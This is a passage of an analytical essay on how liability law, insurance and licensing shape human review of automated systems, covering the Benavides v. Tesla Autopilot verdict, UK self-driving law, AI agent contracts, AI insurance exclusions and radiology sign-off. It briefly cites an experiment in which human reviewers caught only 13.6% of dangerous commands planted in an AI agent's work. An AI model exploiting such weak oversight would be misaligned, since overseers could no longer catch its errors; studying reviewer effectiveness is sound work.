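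Handing control back to the driver is difficult whoever pays. BMW Group's *Skupina BMW postavlja nov mejnik na področju avtomatizirane vožnje* told drivers to be ready to take over within a few seconds. In ten seconds a car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h and 360 metres at 130 km/h, and a driver who has been reading has to understand the traffic within that distance. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) judges that BMW managed this problem without solving it. Level 2 avoids the problem only if the driver is actually watching. When the Engadget reviewer tried Mercedes's hands-free level 2 system, the SUV began to change lanes into the path of a fast-approaching car, and he had to grab the wheel.

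Level 3 seems to have combined the drawbacks of levels 2 and 4. The maker was liable for crashes, as at level 4, but the car still needed a capable driver, as at level 2, so it saved no wages. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, a driverless taxi that runs 4,000 hours a year would save $80,000 a year, which pays for a lot of testing and claims. BMW received a one-time €6,000 per car for its level 3 system. Waymo's business shows that liability alone doesn't deter companies from automating, but liability makes automation a bad deal when the company gets little in return.

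### Benavides v. Tesla

At level 2, the maker can still have to pay part of the damages. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 system. Autopilot would have held the car to 45 mph on that road, but he had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62 mph. He dropped his phone, and while he was bent down looking for it, the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

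McGee, the driver, accepted that watching the road was his job and that nothing had stopped him from preventing the crash. But the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) also records that the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV. The car sounded no alert and did not brake. Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways, yet drivers could switch it on along two-lane country roads like the one where he crashed.

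The order also describes how McGee used Autopilot. In three months he collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use. Hsu and colleagues want firms to keep logs that show whether a human reviewer is paying attention, and Tesla effectively had such a log of McGee's inattention.

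Judge Beth Bloom let the case go to trial. According to Stempel (2025), she wrote that McGee's admitted fault did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, leaving the jury to consider the design and the warnings.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% on Tesla. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million, of which Tesla owed $23.1 million. Tesla also owed $19.5 million to Benavides's estate. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which it did not reduce for McGee's share of the fault. They make up more than four-fifths of the $243 million total.

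Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging a federal appeal court to vacate it (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages it owes, which would cut the total to about $170 million.

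In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It warned that if makers have to pay when reckless drivers override safety features, they will stop offering those features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Tesla's point seems strongest for automatic braking, if it is right that no car at the time braked for objects outside its lane. It is weaker for supervision, because General Motors had sold a hands-free system since 2017 that watched the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. Fear of a verdict like this one gives makers a reason to ensure that drivers are watching the road.

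That incentive has a large gap, because Benavides and Angulo were bystanders. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* reports that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves, and that in most states an injured driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that an earlier jury cleared Tesla altogether in a case about a driver who had been drinking.

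### The person who absorbs the blame

Level 2 can make a driver what Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish describes people with limited control over an automated system who absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

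McGee fits this only partly, since he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator and could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, fits better. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge gave her three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its safety drivers and for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation. Vasquez had some control, since she could have braked, but Uber had given her a monitoring job that people do badly over several hours.

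Tesla once said in a commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it, but the phrase describes nominal involvement well. A company that can pass the blame to a supervisor gains from having one whether or not she catches anything, so liability can keep a human in the role without ensuring that she checks the work effectively.

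British lawmakers have tried to prevent this possibility for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", and prosecutors can't charge her over how the car drives itself. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, explains that responsibility for its driving passes to the manufacturer or software developer. She must still take over when the car properly signals her to, and from then on she is responsible for her own driving.

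The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the car's insurer to pay the victim first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself without supervision. In its 2025 timetable, the UK government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

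The Act protects people from blame but does nothing to keep them watching. A person in a British car will either supervise it and take responsibility for its driving, or do neither until it signals her to take over.

### From cars to AI agents

Interface proposes a similar scale for AI agents. Users would bear most of the liability for agents at levels 1 and 2, where they oversee narrow tasks. Responsibility would begin to move to developers and integrators at levels 3 and 4. At level 5, where the agent acts with minimal human involvement, developers and providers would bear more of it.

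The analogy is weak on who picks the level. The British government decides whether a car counts as self-driving, whereas the deployer of an AI agent usually chooses its permission settings. If liability moved to the developer whenever an agent ran unsupervised, a deployer could escape liability by turning supervision off. Interface ties liability to the control a user can realistically exercise. This partly solves the problem, because a deployer who could have kept approvals on had control. Courts would have to consider the available settings as well as the one in use.

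Contracts currently leave most losses with the deployer. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's guide for business customers, says suppliers typically provide agents "as is" and disclaim responsibility for accuracy. Many contracts exclude lost profits and lost data, and cap the supplier's total liability at the fees paid. If an agent that costs $20,000 a year destroys data worth $1 million, the deployer can recover at most 2% of the loss under such a cap, and nothing if the contract excludes lost data. Contracts also rarely cover claims by third parties, and some insurers now exclude AI losses, so the deployer may have to pay alone.

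Clifford Chance therefore advises customers to require human review of material decisions and to configure agents so that they can't trigger irreversible actions. Like the driver of a level 2 car, the customer answers for the damage and so has a reason to watch. The supplier has less reason to make watching easy. Clifford Chance warns that customers often have no contractual right to see an agent's logs or to override it in real time. A firm in that position can end up taking the blame for failures of its supplier's agent that it had little power to prevent.

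Contracts bind only the parties who sign them, and the European Union's new Product Liability Directive strengthens the claims of injured people outside the contract. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, including software such as AI systems. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence, and can ease the burden of proof where technical complexity makes proving the claim excessively difficult. The maker can't use a contract to escape this liability.

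The maker's liability to the victim also doesn't shrink when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If a court had applied that rule in Florida, Angulo could have claimed his whole loss from Tesla, which could then have pursued McGee for his share. A developer in Europe therefore can't reduce what it owes a victim by arguing that a reviewer should have caught the error.

The directive will not help most deployers, because only individuals can claim. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for property used only for professional purposes or data with any professional use. A company whose agent wipes its customer database must still rely on its contract. An individual whose only loss from an agent's bad advice is money cannot claim under the directive either.

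### When liability keeps a reviewer

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, gives the most developed account of which liability rule would give developers and deployers the right incentives. He is a law professor at KU Leuven in Belgium and analyses mainly American law. He observes that a deployer could in theory prevent harm by checking every output by hand, but that this would remove most of the reason for using an agent. Deployers currently face only negligence claims, so they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. The law doesn't generally require a precaution that costs more than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

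Suppose an agent sends one payment in a thousand to the wrong recipient, nobody can recover the money, and checking a payment costs $5. A reviewer who catches every error is worth using for payments above $5,000. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, the rate for planted commands in Anthropic's test, is worth using only above about $37,000. If the agent becomes ten times more accurate, both thresholds rise tenfold. So as agents improve, the duty to check covers fewer payments, as the cost model predicts for a firm that faces no law.

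Herbosch would go further and make developers strictly liable, so they would pay for harm however careful they had been. He makes exceptions for harm that results from a deployer's informed and voluntary choice, and for systems that largely benefit people other than the developer and deployer. He argues that strict liability would lead developers to improve their agents, give better warnings and make the agents' behaviour easier to explain. Putting Elish's concern in economic terms, he also warns against letting developers escape liability when the deployer was negligent, because that would encourage them to design systems to shift blame to the deployer instead of to prevent harm.

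Strict liability doesn't guarantee that firms will keep human checks either. A firm that must pay for every error will still stop checking when the checks cost more than the errors, and compensate the victims instead. The two rules probably differ more in the kind of check they encourage. Under negligence, a signature can help a firm show that it took reasonable care, even if the person who signed caught nothing. Under strict liability, a signature is no defence, so the firm has reason to pay only for reviewers who prevent losses. Negligence therefore leaves more room for human involvement in name only, at least until a court sees a log like McGee's.

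In Herbosch's account, the deployer's duty of care also grows with how well informed she is. A doctor who understands the limits of a scan-reading tool would face something close to strict liability for relying on it, while the owner of a self-driving car, who can't foresee most of its failures, would face a much lighter duty. Liability should therefore give experts more reason than lay users to keep checking the AI. Developers can change this by accepting the risk themselves, as at least one maker of medical AI has done.

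The middle level may still work for office tasks even though level 3 failed for cars, because an agent about to send $1 million can wait until morning for a person to review the payment, while a car can't pause on a motorway until its driver catches up. On the figures above, a $5 check by even the inattentive reviewer saves an average of $136 on that payment, so the check would be worth its cost until the agent became about 27 times more accurate. On a $50 refund, the same reviewer saves less than a cent. A firm that bears its own losses would keep a person on the large transfer and take people off the refunds. If its customers bore the losses, it would have little financial reason to check either.

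## What insurers will cover without a human check

Most firms insure against large losses, so liability gives them less reason to check an AI agent's work. In the earlier cost model, it was cheapest to check the better agent about every 32 steps when each wasted step cost $100. If insurance covers 90% of that cost, the firm loses only $10 a step, and the cheapest interval between checks is again the whole job. Whether this happens depends on how the policy treats AI.

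Insurers can leave AI unmentioned in a policy, which often means they cover it unintentionally. They can also exclude it, or cover it explicitly for a price and on conditions, often with a low limit. Only the last option lets them influence how a firm supervises its AI agents.

### From silence to exclusion

Insurers call protection they didn't intend to provide "silent" cover. As the law firm Jones Day explains in *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), discrimination by an AI hiring tool may fall under an employer's ordinary employment practices policy. If the insurer ignored AI when it set the premium, a firm that reviews its AI agent's work pays the same as one that doesn't.

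In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard wording for much of the American market, published three exclusion forms for generative AI. Insurers could attach them from January 2026 to commercial general liability policies, which protect businesses against outsiders' claims for injury, damage and wrongs such as defamation. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's description of each form. Some insurers have written their own exclusions, and National Law Review quotes two of them.

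| Exclusion | Insurance it applies to | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
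| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Several specialist liability lines | Any claim arising from anyone's actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |
| Hamilton Select's endorsement | Professional liability | Any claim involving the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI |

Insurers have filed these exclusions quickly. By 31 July 2026, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions, up from none in mid-2025, and 2,369 of them were in force (Rosanes, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Every state but Minnesota had at least one. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed exclusions by April (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*).

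That headline overstates what the count shows, because the records are filings with state regulators, not policies. An insurer that files one form in forty states would presumably account for forty records. AIG told regulators it had no plans to use its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The count also leaves out insurers that don't file their wording with the states, and Rosanes thinks exclusions are probably more widespread among them. By late 2026, insurers clearly had permission to exclude AI nearly everywhere in the US, but it was unclear how many customers had lost cover.

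An exclusion makes the firm bear its own losses again, which in the cost model brings the interval back to about 32 steps. But it applies whether or not anyone checked the work. The broadest ISO form excludes any claim arising out of generative AI, and Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the AI may be a vendor's or a consultant's. A builder whose engineers check every AI-assisted estimate therefore seems to lose cover just as surely as one who sends estimates out unread.

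The incentive also depends on the firm knowing that it has lost cover. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that supplies AI risk evidence to underwriters, says many firms have lost protection without notice. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, also reports that she cautions that an insurer that files an exclusion may not have applied it. A small firm that couldn't pay a large judgment has less to lose than its victim does, with or without insurance.

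### What the sellers of AI cover test

Some insurers sell AI cover. According to Newsmax, Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, covers both companies that build models and companies that use them. Its HSB division began selling AI liability insurance to small businesses in March 2026. That policy covers, for example, water damage caused by a chatbot's installation guide, according to AI Central.

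Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a model for vulnerabilities before it offers cover, and assesses whether the client's risk management meets international standards. It declines mental health applications and anything related to medical diagnostics. So it avoids some of the work where a human check would seem most valuable, instead of covering it on condition that someone checks it.

None of Armilla's tests, as Newsmax describes them, involves a person approving the agent's output. Phil Dawson, Armilla's head of AI policy, says that firms use advanced AI to "substantially replace human assistance and oversight" in decisions.

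The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, requires tests before deployment, safeguards against harmful or out-of-scope output, and continued monitoring, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, used the certification to offer insurance for its voice agents. *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* says organisations can now insure an agent much as they would an employee. AIUC writes the standard, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, so it could gain from certifying too freely, although claims against bad agents would presumably cost it money.

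### An invented line in a patient's notes

Malpractice cover can depend on whether a human was involved in the error. In an example from National Law Review, an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, invents a critical line. Nobody catches it, and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis. If the doctor read the note and missed the error, this is an ordinary malpractice claim and her insurer should pay. If the invented line automatically filled in a prescription order or triggered triage in an emergency department, no person made the mistake, and it is unclear whether a policy written for professional errors applies.

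| Policy | Doctor read the note and missed the error | The note triggered the order automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice, no AI exclusion | Should pay | Uncertain, depends on the wording |
| Malpractice, with wording like Hamilton's | Insurer could probably refuse | Insurer could probably refuse |
| General liability | Unlikely, since it excludes professional services | Unlikely, for the same reason |
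| Cyber | Unlikely, unless the wording is unusually broad | Unlikely, unless the wording is unusually broad |
| The scribe vendor's own policy | Possible, but the contract may cap recovery | Possible, but the contract may cap recovery |

The column a case falls into matters only under the first policy, but many doctors may have a policy like it. In October 2025 an executive at The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that it had no AI exclusion and would defend a doctor if AI played a role in a claim. She said some other insurers were introducing special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI.

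A hospital with such a policy has a reason to send every order past a doctor, because her involvement makes the claim easier to recover. It has much less reason to make sure that she reads each note. Malpractice insurance covers carelessness, so it would normally pay even if she signed after a glance. If she sees 25 patients a day and needs two minutes to read each note properly, reading them all takes 50 minutes, while signing them all takes perhaps two. Either way, a patient's family is more likely to be compensated than if the order had gone through automatically, but the patient would have been protected only if she had read the note properly.

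Malpractice insurers do urge doctors to read AI notes. TMLT, which insures doctors in Texas, calls reviewing them imperative and asks how safe automatic signatures are. It also cites guidance from the federation of state medical boards that doctors remain fully responsible for their records, however those records were produced. But it offers this as risk management advice, not as a policy term.

### Whether any insurer requires a sign-off

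No insurer appears to have published a policy or underwriting questionnaire that requires a person to sign off on an AI system's output as a condition of cover, and no published insurance standard seems to require it either. Some insurers may ask for it privately, since they seldom publish the questions they ask applicants.

AIUC-1 comes fairly close, since it requires an alert system that flags high-risk outputs for human review, though the software decides which outputs to flag. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, AIUC also calls for a named, accountable decision-maker for material or high-risk deployments. That person approves the agent once, after which it may make thousands of unreviewed decisions. AI Central reports that QBE, an Australian insurer, will cover fines under the European Union's AI Act if the policyholder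 can show that it complied with the Act's governance framework. The Act calls for human oversight of high-risk systems, so the policy could make oversight a condition of cover for some firms, though oversight needn't mean approving each output.

What a firm writes on its application can also become a condition of its cover. National Law Review warns that an inaccurate description of a firm's AI use could give the insurer grounds to cancel the policy after a serious claim. A similar dispute arose in cyber insurance in 2022, when Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity, but Travelers said it did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A firm that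 claims its staff review every AI output, but lets them approve in bulk, may be taking the same risk.

### How far insurers can act as regulators

Cyber insurance gives some reason to expect that insurers will set tighter conditions for AI later. In 2014 ISO introduced a data breach exclusion for general liability policies, which Carlton Fields describes in *Standard CGL Policy Form Adds Data Breach Coverage Exclusion*. Businesses turned to separate cyber policies, and after ransomware claims rose around 2020, insurers began to ask for multi-factor authentication, secure backups and software that detects intruders. AI exclusions look like the start of the same sequence, but businesses have fewer alternatives this time. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found no standalone product from state-approved insurers to replace the coverage contractors had lost.

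Legal scholars disagree about how much insurers can change their customers' behaviour. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can regulate behaviour, sometimes better than the state, because they collect data on losses, set prices by risk, and can inspect customers or refuse them. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that this power is often overstated. Finding out which precautions work is expensive, and competitors can copy the findings, so insurers often do better by pricing a risk roughly or avoiding it than by reducing it.

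AI Central is closer to the first view, noting that exclusions take effect at renewal without any legislature or enforcement agency. But regulators normally tell firms what to do, and a blanket exclusion doesn't specify how to supervise an agent. The exclusions, which are the main development of 2026, therefore fit Abraham and Schwarcz's view better. Armilla and AIUC behave more as Ben-Shahar and Logue would predict, but Kenneally says specialist AI policies are usually narrow and can have low limits.

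The usual cyber requirements wouldn't help much with AI. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026, and in 329 of them she judged that no standard cyber control would have made a real difference. Multi-factor authentication can establish who is logged in, but not whether an authorised agent's decision is right. A human reviewer could in principle judge that, but an insurer can't check that a reviewer is paying attention as easily as it can check a login setting. It would have to ask for something like the planted errors that Hsu and colleagues propose.

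An insurer that did measure reviewers might not want them. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 consequential actions a year and gets one wrong, and the mistake costs $50,000. Having a person approve each action at $5 costs the firm $50,000 a year. If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, as the testers did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, they save the insurer $6,800, so it could offer a discount of at most that much, far less than the approvals cost. A classifier that catches 89% saves $44,500 and could justify a much larger discount. Real reviewers may do better on errors they understand, but at these prices even reviewers who caught every error would save only the $50,000 they cost.

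### Pricing the risk instead of checking the work

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that firms should stop using human review by default. They say firms keep a person in the workflow so that someone is accountable when an agent makes a costly mistake. The paper proposes that an insurer instead take on the loss for a premium, and that firms use review only where it prevents more loss than it costs.

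The method sets the premium for each job from a record of what the agent did. A program sorts the agent's actions into types such as reading, writing, deleting and moving money. It then scores each action for irreversibility, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the job it comes, and how clearly any harm would trace back to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads a file adds no risk. The program combines these scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate the expected claim. It uses written rules rather than a language model's judgment so that a claims adjuster can check the result. The premium is the expected claim plus a surcharge for the worst outcomes.

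In 25,000 simulated jobs, charging every user of a product the same price missed the expected claim by $17,700 on average, and pricing by job cut this to $569. Better pricing didn't make severe losses smaller, because a premium only moves a loss to the insurer. Reviewing or isolating risky actions reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72% on 1,000 records of real coding agents. This method intervened in 18.8% of jobs, while a panel of AI judges had to review 51.3% to get the same protection.

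The argument is good within its limits, but the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Insurers have no record of settled claims to calibrate against. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, described claims so far as very limited in October. Xu and colleagues therefore simulated the losses, using public incidents as a guide to their size. An expert audit left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the way the program sorts jobs but not the dollar amounts. The same scores help decide both when to intervene and how large the simulated loss is, so the simulation is not a fully independent test of the method. The method also assumes how much of a loss a review prevents, which Anthropic's experiment found to be low.

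Xu and colleagues limit their claim to agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and a history of comparable jobs. They don't think an insurer can price a general-purpose agent this way. Even for a narrow role, the insurer needs a record of past jobs, and Li observes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents leave thin audit trails and don't behave the same way every time. The developer or platform that runs the agent sees far more than an outside insurer does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that whoever observes an agent best will be able to price its risk and step in, which would put platforms in competition with insurers.

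If this kind of insurance works, it would probably weaken the middle level. A person would look at a job only if its expected loss was high enough, and most jobs would run unseen. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) makes a related proposal to price each action that has outside effects before it runs, against a reserve that shrinks as the agent uses up its authority. Neither approach includes a regular point at which someone reads the plan.

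### When one model fails everywhere

Insurance works because most customers don't have an accident in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss from its agent, so the expected claim is $10,000 per firm. If the losses are independent, the average claim will typically be within about $1,000 of that, and a modest margin on the premium is enough.

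Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same model, with a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that costs every firm $1 million. The expected claim per firm is still $10,000, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion in a year with a faulty update. The standard deviation of the average claim rises from about $1,000 to about $100,000, and signing up more customers doesn't reduce it. Xu and colleagues show more generally that if a shared failure happens with probability q, the variance of the average claim is at least q(1 − q) times the square of the difference between the average claim in a shared failure and in a normal period.

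Insurance Intel's *ISO Makes AI Excludable* compares this to a catastrophe, since one upstream change can reach thousands of insured firms at once. AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from one failed model. Deloitte projects that AI insurance premiums worldwide could reach $4.8 billion by 2032, according to Newsmax. About ten losses of the size Kalinich calls manageable would use up that year's premiums. Xu and colleagues conclude that shared failures need payout limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop, even if an insurer prices individual jobs well. In their simulations, the heaviest surcharge for extreme losses raised the insurer's solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the cover.

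Shared failures also give insurers a reason to value human checks, one that no single customer has. Suppose a faulty update makes every output wrong, and each firm's staff look at one output in a hundred and catch 13.6% of the errors they see. A single firm would produce about 735 bad outputs before anyone there noticed. Across 10,000 firms, about 14 people would notice by the time each firm had produced one. If they reported the error to an insurer that could warn the other firms, very light checking by everyone would limit a loss that no firm could limit alone. This would fail if the error looked right to every reviewer or affected only rare cases. Insurers would also have to require the checks and collect the reports, and many are finding it easier to exclude AI from coverage altogether.

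## Medical tasks that need a licensed signature

Insurers can decide every year whether to require human review, but licensing laws reserve certain decisions for people with a licence however reliable the software becomes. Medicine is a good test of how well these laws protect human review, because software already matches specialists at a few narrow tasks and US states generally let only licensed clinicians diagnose patients or prescribe drugs.

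### Three rules behind one signature

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, sign nearly every American scan report because of three kinds of rule. State laws make it illegal to diagnose patients without a licence, which software can't hold. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays separately for taking a scan and for interpreting it, and pays for the interpretation only if a clinician has written a report. Under malpractice law, a patient whose tumour went unnoticed can sue the doctor who signed, so hospitals want a doctor's name on the report.

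None of these rules sets how long the doctor must look. Nobody routinely rereads a scan that a radiologist has called normal, whereas a lawyer who signs an unread brief risks the opponent looking up the cases. Mammography is a partial exception, because federal law requires clinics to follow up their suspicious readings and compare them with biopsy results. A radiologist who signed mammograms without looking would eventually have an unusually low cancer detection rate.

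Clinicians often sign ordinary repeat prescriptions with little individual review, as Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office was defending a trial of automated refills, so it had a reason to describe the human standard as low, but few doctors would dispute that description.

Licensing, payment and malpractice rules usually all favor keeping a doctor involved, which makes it hard to tell which one is responsible. The most informative cases are those where one of these rules was relaxed while the others stayed in place.

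### Radiologists after ten years of AI

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

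Most of these tools do one job on one kind of scan, such as marking a possible lung nodule, measuring a heart chamber, sharpening a blurry image or moving a suspected stroke to the top of the radiologist's queue. But a radiologist who reads a chest scan has to notice anything that is wrong with the chest. The evidence for the tools is also limited. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 devices listed by the end of 2025 reached the market through the 510(k) process, which required their makers to show that a device was substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not that it helped patients. Only 3 of 1,357 cleared devices had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. The number of listed devices is therefore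 little evidence of whether any hospital could do without the radiologist.

Congress has also given some developers a reason to keep a clinician involved. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains, software that advises a professional can fall outside FDA regulation if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses scans doesn't qualify for this exemption.

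Radiologists have done well in the meantime. Deena Mousa reported in a 2025 essay for the magazine *Works in Progress* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts that year, 4% more than in 2024. She also reported that radiologists' average income was $520,000, up 48% since 2015. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. The Neiman Institute, a research body funded by radiologists, expects their number to grow by about 26% between 2023 and 2055 even if the number of training places stays the same, while demand for scans grows by 17% to 27%.

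These figures don't show that the signature saved radiologists' jobs. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. If software halved the reading time and nothing else changed, hospitals would need 18% fewer radiologist hours. Growth of 3% a year in the number of scans would make up for that in less than seven years. Radiologists could probably have kept most of their jobs without a signature rule, and the rule could stay in place even if hospitals employed far fewer of them.

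The payment rule does explain why American hospitals have hardly tried to remove the reader. A hospital that dropped its radiologist's interpretation would lose the fee for it, and the savings would go to Medicare and private insurers, which don't decide who reads the scan. Hospitals therefore have little financial reason to make the change, so a health system that keeps its own savings is a better test.

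### One reader instead of two

Public breast screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, so a programme can drop one reader and still have a doctor's name on every result. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested this in a public programme in southern Sweden.

Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either standard double reading or reading supported by Transpara, an AI program that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The radiologists could see the program's assessment. The table combines the detection results that Hernström and colleagues published in 2025 with the trial's final results from 2026.

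| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back for more tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |

Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers than those without it, with 44% fewer readings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

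Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the patient, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, the ones that appear between screenings. There were 12% fewer with AI support, a difference that chance could explain but that was enough to show that the new method was no worse. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, adds that most of the extra cancers found with AI support were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit, though small cancers are also the most likely to be harmless.

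MASAI didn't test whether the remaining radiologist was necessary, but a comparison of two Transpara versions on Norwegian mammograms gives a rough idea. The version MASAI used gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version gave that score to 93.5%. If nobody read the mammograms with lower scores, the programme would miss the remaining 12.9% or 6.5%. Suppose screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women and 900 of the women score below 10. A radiologist would then have to read about 1,160 low-scoring mammograms to find one cancer with the older version, and about 2,300 with the newer one. At an illustrative $3 a reading, each cancer would cost about $3,500 or $6,900 to find. Few health systems would consider that wasteful, so the last reader may be worth paying for even without a legal requirement, although the cost per cancer roughly doubled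 with one software update.

Sweden's public screening programme pays its own radiologists, and its doctors were willing to drop most second readings. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Germany's national programme requires two independent radiologists, so a clinic can't use the same kind of software to drop the second reading. A rule that specifies the number of readers protects the second reader's role better than a general licensing law does, and would do so even if the second reader added nothing.

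### Doctor plus AI against AI alone

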